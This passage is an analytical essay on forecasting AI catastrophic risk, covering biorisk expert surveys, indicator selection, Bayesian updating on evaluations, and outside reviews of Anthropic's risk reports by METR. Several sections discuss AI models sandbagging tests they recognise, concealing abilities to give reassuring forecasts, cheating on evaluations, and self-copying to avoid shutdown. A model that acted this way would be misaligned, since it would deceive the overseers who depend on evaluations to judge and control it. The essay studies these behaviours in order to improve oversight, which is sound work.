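Most participants expected no model to do this well until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the size of the predicted increase prompted the researchers to test human teams for comparison. They found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports a separate comparison with individuals, in which o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

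The original 0.3% therefore depended on underestimating how soon a model would reach the threshold. For a forecaster who gave both medians, 0.3% has to be a weighted average of 1.5% and some lower probability that applies if no model reaches the threshold. A 20% chance of reaching it by early 2026 would contribute 0.2 × 1.5%, which is already 0.3%. So the forecaster must have put the chance at 20% or less, when a model had in fact already reached the threshold or was about to.

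The experts would not necessarily say 1.5% now. When they imagined a model passing the test by 2026, they may have pictured other rapid advances too. After the early result, they might also decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought. Their estimates also depended on safeguards. In another scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

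Finding out would require asking the same panel again, but no second round appears to have been published. The study gives estimates from a single point in time, along with conditional forecasts. Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) does the same, converting possible test results into expected deaths from attacks by lone terrorists. Righetti made the main estimates alone, and six specialists and five superforecasters gave their own for comparison.

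### Asking again after a laboratory trial

The Institute did question its forecasters again in a separate survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey accompanied a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models from the summer of 2025.

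Before the results came out, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three of the main tasks.

| Group of novices | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off at 30% and 40%.

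The forecasters had also estimated the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

A small change in the forecasts seems reasonable. The two success rates correspond to only about five and four people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models. The forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by then, so it is impossible to say how much of the change came from the trial. This may also be why their estimates were closer together the second time, so the closer agreement is not strong evidence that the trial settled their disagreements.

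Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the novices with language models succeeded and 5% of those without, the forecasters' median probability of an outbreak would be 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The forecasters expected neither result, and their median prediction was that 7% of novices using language models would succeed in 2026.

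In the same year, the virology test showed that models could outdo most specialists at solving written laboratory problems, but the laboratory trial found that access to models did not measurably help novices in a real laboratory. A panel would probably have raised its estimate if it had seen only the test and lowered it if it had seen only the trial. The surveys' estimates can't simply be combined in one calculation, partly because the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths.

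### Choosing indicators by how much the answer would matter

The Institute has also worked on how to choose indicators. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023 about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee named an event that would noticeably change their estimate if it happened by a certain date, such as 2030. Then, assuming it had happened, they named a later event that would change the estimate further. The result is a branching diagram with a probability of extinction for each path.

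The researchers turned the events into 75 precise forecasting questions and ranked them by *value of information*, which is how much the answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give the formula:

**value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]**

Here p is the current probability of the harm, q is the probability that the indicator event happens, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the harm if it does and if it doesn't. H measures uncertainty:

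**H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)**

It is zero when x is 0 or 1 and highest when x is 0.5. This is the same quantity as the mutual information in the Guadeloupe network.

Suppose a forecaster gives the median figures of 0.3% and 1.5% and thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will pass the virology test by early 2026. If no model passes, the probability of an epidemic falls from 0.3% to about 0.17%. Learning the result would remove about 7.5% of the forecaster's uncertainty. If the forecaster thinks a pass is only 1% likely, learning the result would remove only 0.6%, because the forecaster is already almost certain what it will be.

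Ranking indicators by value of information sensibly gives a low rank to dramatic events that will probably never happen. But the ranking relies on the forecaster's own estimate of how probable they are, and most of the biology panel thought the virology result was years away. The ranking could have led them to drop the indicator that was about to change.

Eight superforecasters rated the questions in the conditional trees study. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective, but knowing the answer would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty about extinction. The sample was small, and the forecasters made some judgements in a minute or less.

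In a related 2023 project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about an existential catastrophe from AI and 11 sceptics. They looked for questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer. The best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair from opposite sides, the answer would narrow the gap between their probabilities from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in many other AI capabilities mattered less to the participants.

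Both projects provide for revision, but slowly. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030 whether the forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Until then, anyone can forecast four of the indicators, and the probability of extinction given each, on the forecasting website Metaculus (Metaculus' *Conditional Trees*, 2024).

Interviews and question-writing take a lot of work, so Dai and colleagues tested whether AI models could propose the indicators. Eight models each suggested one indicator for each of 293 questions on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The researchers scored each indicator by how far the market's price moved when the answer to the indicator question became known. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. Scores rose with general ability, so newer models may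 do better. But the test used busy markets whose questions had already resolved, and a rare catastrophe has no such record of prices and outcomes.

### Probabilities without an indicator

A survey covering many more AI risks did not link its probabilities to any test. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk, the experts divided their probability for the next five years among levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

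The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks. Among the five most severe risks, AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest figure, at 21.5%. With practical safety measures in place, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These figures are far higher than those in the biology surveys, where an annual risk of 0.3% amounts to only about 1.5% over five years. Much of the difference may come from the definitions, because the Delphi study also counted financial losses and damage to things like democracy and privacy. Its 24 risks also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that one event, such as the use of AI to make a biological weapon, could belong under two headings. If each risk had a 5% chance even with safety measures, treating them all as independent would put the chance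 of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 at about 71%, but it would count such an event twice.

The experts could change their answers over three rounds, but they were responding to one another and not to new evidence about AI, so the study is a single snapshot. Its probabilities can help governments decide which risks deserve attention, but they don't show how far the 21.5% should move when a model passes or fails a particular test. The researchers would have to survey the experts again to find that out.

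## Which practices carry over to AI evaluations

A probability of harm from AI, like a probability of eruption, goes out of date when new evidence arrives. Most methods that observatories and intelligence agencies use to revise their estimates would also work for AI, though few would work unchanged. AI differs most from those two fields in how the signals relate to the harm.

### A precondition instead of a symptom

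Tremor is a symptom of rising magma, so volcanologists infer the magma from the tremor. A dangerous ability in an AI model, by contrast, contributes to any harm that follows. It resembles an army's strength, which an attacker needs but may never use.

This changes the questions that experts can sensibly answer. At Whakaari, they could estimate how probable a burst of earthquakes was if an eruption followed. The equivalent question for AI is how probable a high test score is if an epidemic follows. That question is awkward because the epidemic would not be the cause of the score. It is more natural to ask how probable an epidemic is if models have the ability.

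A test score is a symptom of a model's ability, so a full estimate needs both the probability of the score with and without the ability and the probability of harm with and without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A model with this ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and a model without it 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that the model has the ability from 20% to 43%. If the annual probability of an epidemic is 1% with the ability and 0.1% without it, the pass raises the overall estimate from 0.28% to 0.49%.

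Further passes could not raise that estimate above 1%, because someone would still have to misuse the model and succeed. Murray and colleagues cite a formula that multiplies the probability that the ability exists by the probability that someone misuses it, and then by the probability that the misuse causes harm. A capability evaluation provides evidence mainly about the first of these probabilities.

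The absence of a precondition is more reassuring than the absence of a symptom. Volcanoes can erupt with little tremor, but an attack that requires a certain ability from a model cannot happen if no model has that ability. When a model fails a test of the ability, the result can therefore be very reassuring, provided that the model failed because it lacks the ability and not because the testers used it badly.

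### Starting without a base rate

Christophersen and colleagues compared the Whakaari experts' estimate of a 28% chance of eruption per month with decades of eruption records and could see that it was too high. No AI-enabled epidemic has killed 100,000 people, so a panel estimating the chance of the worst AI harms has no similar record to check its estimates against.

A record without any events sets an upper limit on the probability, as Murray and colleagues note about biological weapons, but that limit can be very high. Capable chatbots have been public for about four years. At the usual 95% confidence level, four years without a catastrophe rule out only annual probabilities above about 53%. Ruling out an annual probability above 0.3% would take about 1,000 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

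Base rates remain useful for common harms such as ransomware, where experts can start from the number of attacks last year and estimate how much AI would change it. For a catastrophe, the panel should at least repeat its calculation with several starting probabilities. Depending on the starting probability, a result with a likelihood ratio of 5 could raise the estimate from 0.03% to 0.15% or from 3% to 13%.

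### Stating the answer before the result arrives

Experts can say in advance how much each possible test result would change their probability estimates, and they are already asked to do this in the biology surveys. The practice carries over well to AI evaluations, as long as the questions are about how likely the harm is if a model has the ability.

One reaction to a recent result shows what happens without it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reported a "strong" update toward AI soon automating AI research completely, but only a "moderate" update toward progress then continuing to accelerate until it produced superintelligence.

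Davidson explains the second update step by step. Better models provide more research labour, the labour produces more research, and the research produces better models. Davidson thinks the evidence strengthens the first step a great deal and the second only slightly, because a shortage of computing power could still hold research back. A critic can therefore see which step to dispute. But a "strong" update could raise a probability from 20% to either 30% or 70%, and Davidson chose the word after seeing the evidence.

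Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor updates after reading the same assessment because he had already expected something like it. If both writers had recorded their probabilities beforehand, readers could tell how much of the difference between their updates came from disagreement about what the result meant, and how much from one of them being more surprised by it.

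Recording the numbers also makes it possible to check whether they fit together. If q is the probability of a certain test result, then:

**P(harm) = q × P(harm, given the result) + (1 − q) × P(harm, given no such result)**

In the larger biology survey, the experts' median estimates were 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the virology result. The table shows what each value of q would imply if one person held both views.

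| Probability of the test result (q) | Implied probability of an epidemic without that result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% |
| 5% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.17% |
| 20% | 0% |
| 30% | Negative, so impossible |

An expert who gave the result a probability of 20%, the limit, would have to believe that an epidemic could happen only if a model achieved the result. An expert who thinks most of the risk would remain even if no model achieved it has to give the result a probability well below 20%.

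This limit applies to one person's answers. Medians can break it even when every expert is consistent, because each median may come from a different person, as with these three invented experts:

| | Epidemic | Epidemic, given the result | Probability of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 50% |
| Expert C | 2% | 3% | 40% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 40% |

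The organiser should therefore check each expert's numbers before pooling them, and let experts correct any that conflict.

A panel can also use a likelihood ratio, because it measures how strongly two things go together, whether or not one causes the other. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if an epidemic is coming as it is otherwise. Seeing that result doubles the odds of an epidemic, which raises a probability of 0.3% to about 0.6%.

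Suppose a second test measures exactly the same ability, so that every model passes both tests or neither. A pass on the second then adds no information, and the probability stays at 0.6%. An analyst who doubled the odds again would report 1.2%, and one who doubled them for each of ten such tests would report 75%. Few real tests overlap completely, so the panel should ask how surprising a second pass would be given the first.

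### Upcoming results as seed questions

Carefully chosen evaluation results could also serve as seed questions. New models come out every few months, so the answers arrive quickly, and experts cannot look them up beforehand.

METR's *time horizon* is an obvious candidate for a monitoring indicator. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

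In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. This is close to Cotra's first forecast and far below the second. But METR measured it on new, harder tasks, so it is not a clean test of either forecast.

A panel's organiser can avoid some of this trouble by naming the test version and asking what figure the testers will publish. Current measurements are too imprecise to answer a question about the model's true ability. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

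Twenty scores from a single new model would make poor seed questions because they share a cause, and Calleo studied this kind of dependence. Spreading the questions over several developers and releases reduces the dependence, but forecasters can still make the same mistake. For example, according to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected AI to speed up AI research substantially, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before and attributed most of the increase to AI.

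Someone who predicts test scores well may still misjudge what criminals will do with a model. A good set of seed questions would therefore include some about trials with novices and counts of recorded attacks, which are closer to the harm. Even such a set would not justify the extreme weights that the Classical Model can produce.

### Thresholds that the developer can move

Developers of advanced AI already use pre-agreed thresholds. Their safety frameworks typically name an ability and the precautions the company will take once a model has it. But Murray and colleagues point out that these thresholds apply to what models can do, which is only the source of the risk. Crossing one, like the start of unrest at Campi Flegrei, is a good reason to investigate more closely, but it doesn't provide the probability of harm that the cost-loss rule requires.

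Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can also be difficult. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models up to 15 July, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, read METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that AI had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. The experts at Whakaari had similar trouble deciding whether the rate of earthquakes was "high".

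A precise threshold would be of limited help because the measurements are so uncertain. METR's range for the current rate of progress ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so any threshold inside that range would leave room for dispute. The sliding scale used at Campi Flegrei would have the same problem here. With invented thresholds of 4 and 16 hours, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes gives a degree of anomaly of 0.01, but the two ends of its confidence interval give 0 and 1, the lowest and highest possible values.

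The August report also included new versions of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be reasonable, since the thresholds at Campi Flegrei and in Auckland went out of date too. Unlike the volcanologists, though, Anthropic is setting limits on its own product, and a company has an obvious interest in raising a threshold that its models are about to reach.

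The simplest protection is to apply both the old and new thresholds to the same models for at least one report, much as the seismic stations at Ruapehu overlapped. The same approach works when testers replace a test. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that updating its set of tasks had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. If testers run several models on both the old and new sets, they can see how much of a rise in scores comes from the change in tasks.

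### How often to ask again

Asking a panel again, both on a schedule and after certain triggers, carries over easily, but the scheduled intervals have to be much shorter. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every six months or a little longer between 2019 and 2025. The table shows how much time horizons would grow between two panel meetings.

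| Time between estimates | Growth in time horizon at the current rate |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.2 times |
| 13 weeks | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |

A panel that met once a year, as the Montserrat committee now does, would be judging very different models each time, although a time horizon ten times as long does not make harm ten times as likely. New Zealand's 13-week window seems a reasonable maximum.

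Triggers for updating a probability could include the release of a more capable model, a named test result, a serious incident or the failure of an important safeguard. Montserrat's rule that a probability expires at the next significant event would suit major releases. However, developers use new models internally before they release them. Mowshowitz argues that the recent acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models, and that public models alone could suggest a single jump. A panel that waited for releases would often meet too late, so developers would have to tell it when they started using a new model internally.

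Experts have limited time for such meetings, but AI forecasters could give a new estimate every day between them. Their record on ordinary questions is now good. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on the forecasting website Metaculus. The professionals' team led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

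de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In August, with AI agents holding five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, de Neufville thought they were close to human performance.

These results are limited evidence about rare disasters. The difference between the two teams could be due to chance, but that does not prove they are equally good, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The questions also resolved within months, whereas questions about catastrophes usually take longer. Many bots may use the same few underlying models, so their forecasts could agree without being independent. A model that concealed its abilities could also give a falsely reassuring forecast about whether AI models are dangerous. This concern is already practical,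 since Anthropic's August report included Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment.

The safest use of AI forecasters is probably to trigger a new round of questions to the human panel, as was suggested for the network at Ruapehu. The organisers should also select the bots by their record. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did. This supports Cooke's case for weighting forecasters by performance, at least when many of them are weak.

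### Judging results that someone else has chosen

On Montserrat, one body monitored the volcano and another assessed the longer-term risk. Separating these roles matters more for AI, because a developer, unlike an observatory, may profit from reassuring results.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show that outsiders can find problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the evidence was inadequate for the conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

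In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different danger, that models might act on goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Because those abilities are growing so fast, a judgement that depends on their limits should cover only a short period.

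These reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, much as the Montserrat committee relied on the observatory's data. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had far more access for its November assessment, including internal test scores and interviews with staff. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR described the redacted evidence in general terms and said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, which outside readers can't judge for themselves.

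Even accurate test results can lose almost all their value as evidence if a developer publishes only the most reassuring ones. In an invented example, a safe model gives a reassuring result on a test 90% of the time, and a dangerous model does so 60% of the time. One such result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of safety. If the developer runs three independent tests and publishes only the most reassuring result, the chance that it is reassuring rises to 99.9% for the safe model and 93.6% for the dangerous one, and the ratio falls to 1.07. A panel therefore needs a list of the planned tests before the developer runs them and every result afterwards.

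Unlike the Montserrat committee, METR runs evaluations as well as judging the risk, so a separate panel would be useful for checking METR's tests too. The conclusions in these reports and reviews are also given only in words. Anthropic called the risk from automated research "very low" in February and "low" in August, and METR agreed both times. Readers cannot tell whether the probability rose slightly or tenfold, so a panel should give numbers.

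### Which tests to keep

Removing uninformative indicators also carries over, though the panel has to repeat it often. A test may separate dangerous models from harmless ones this year, but if every new model passes it next year, a pass will then have a likelihood ratio of 1.

METR's tasks came close to this point in early 2026. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few difficult tasks left, one or two more successes can significantly lengthen a model's time horizon, as *How to game the METR plot* points out for a range of task lengths with only 14 tasks. Most tasks in that range were hacking challenges or machine-learning problems, which developers train their models to do. A higher score may therefore partly reflect training on similar tasks.

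Comparing test results with performance on real work could show how far the results generalise. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that AI completes inside those companies. It compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time with estimates derived from general capability scores. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that this gap is widening. If so, rising scores would increasingly overstate progress on real work, whereas with a constant gap they would still show which models were more capable.

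A panel should be slower to drop a test because it expects no model to pass soon, as the early virology result showed.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In its August report, Anthropic listed as one limitation of its assessment that such awareness might be more common than it believed. Intelligence warning is a closer parallel here than volcano monitoring, because an army may disguise its preparations.

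Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability. Models with the ability fail the test 10% of the time, and models without it fail 95% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability drops from 20% to 2.6%. If models with the ability also deliberately fail half the tests they would otherwise pass, the probability drops only to 12.6%. A pass would still be fairly strong evidence of the ability, because a model can hide a skill more easily than it can fake one.

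Testers have some ways to check whether a model is failing on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating, so a high score can mislead too. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR more confidence in the results, although this again meant relying on the developer. A panel should treat such checks as separate indicators, and give little weight to a model's failure on a test when those checks are missing.

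### Scoring forecasts when safeguards change

The panel cannot usefully score its forecasts of the worst harms, because even a hundred years without one would barely distinguish an annual probability of 0.3% from one of 0.6%. It can still score its forecasts of test results, laboratory trials and common crimes. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that if a numerical model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears, researchers have a clear reason to revise the model.

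Safeguards complicate even these scores. If a forecast gives a high probability of harm, the developer may restrict its model, or a government may pass a law. If those measures prevent the harm, the forecast may look wrong, as can happen with a warning of military attack.

The panel can reduce this problem by stating which safeguards it assumes and giving separate probabilities for other cases. SaferAI's pilot study on malware did part of this. Murray and colleagues told the experts to assume that attackers could use the model's abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by obtaining a copy. They did not ask how likely attackers were to have this access.

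The more worried group of experts put attackers' chance of success at 58% with a model that can solve the fourth of the five tasks, compared with 25% without a model. If attackers had a 90% chance of getting access to the model, their overall chance of success would be 55%. If better safeguards cut their chance of access to 30%, their overall chance of success would fall to 35%, even though the model's benchmark score would be the same.

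Estimating access separately means experts don't have to reconsider what the benchmark shows every time a developer changes its safeguards. The panel can also score its access estimates within a few weeks of a model's release, because testers can measure by then how often people get past the safeguards.
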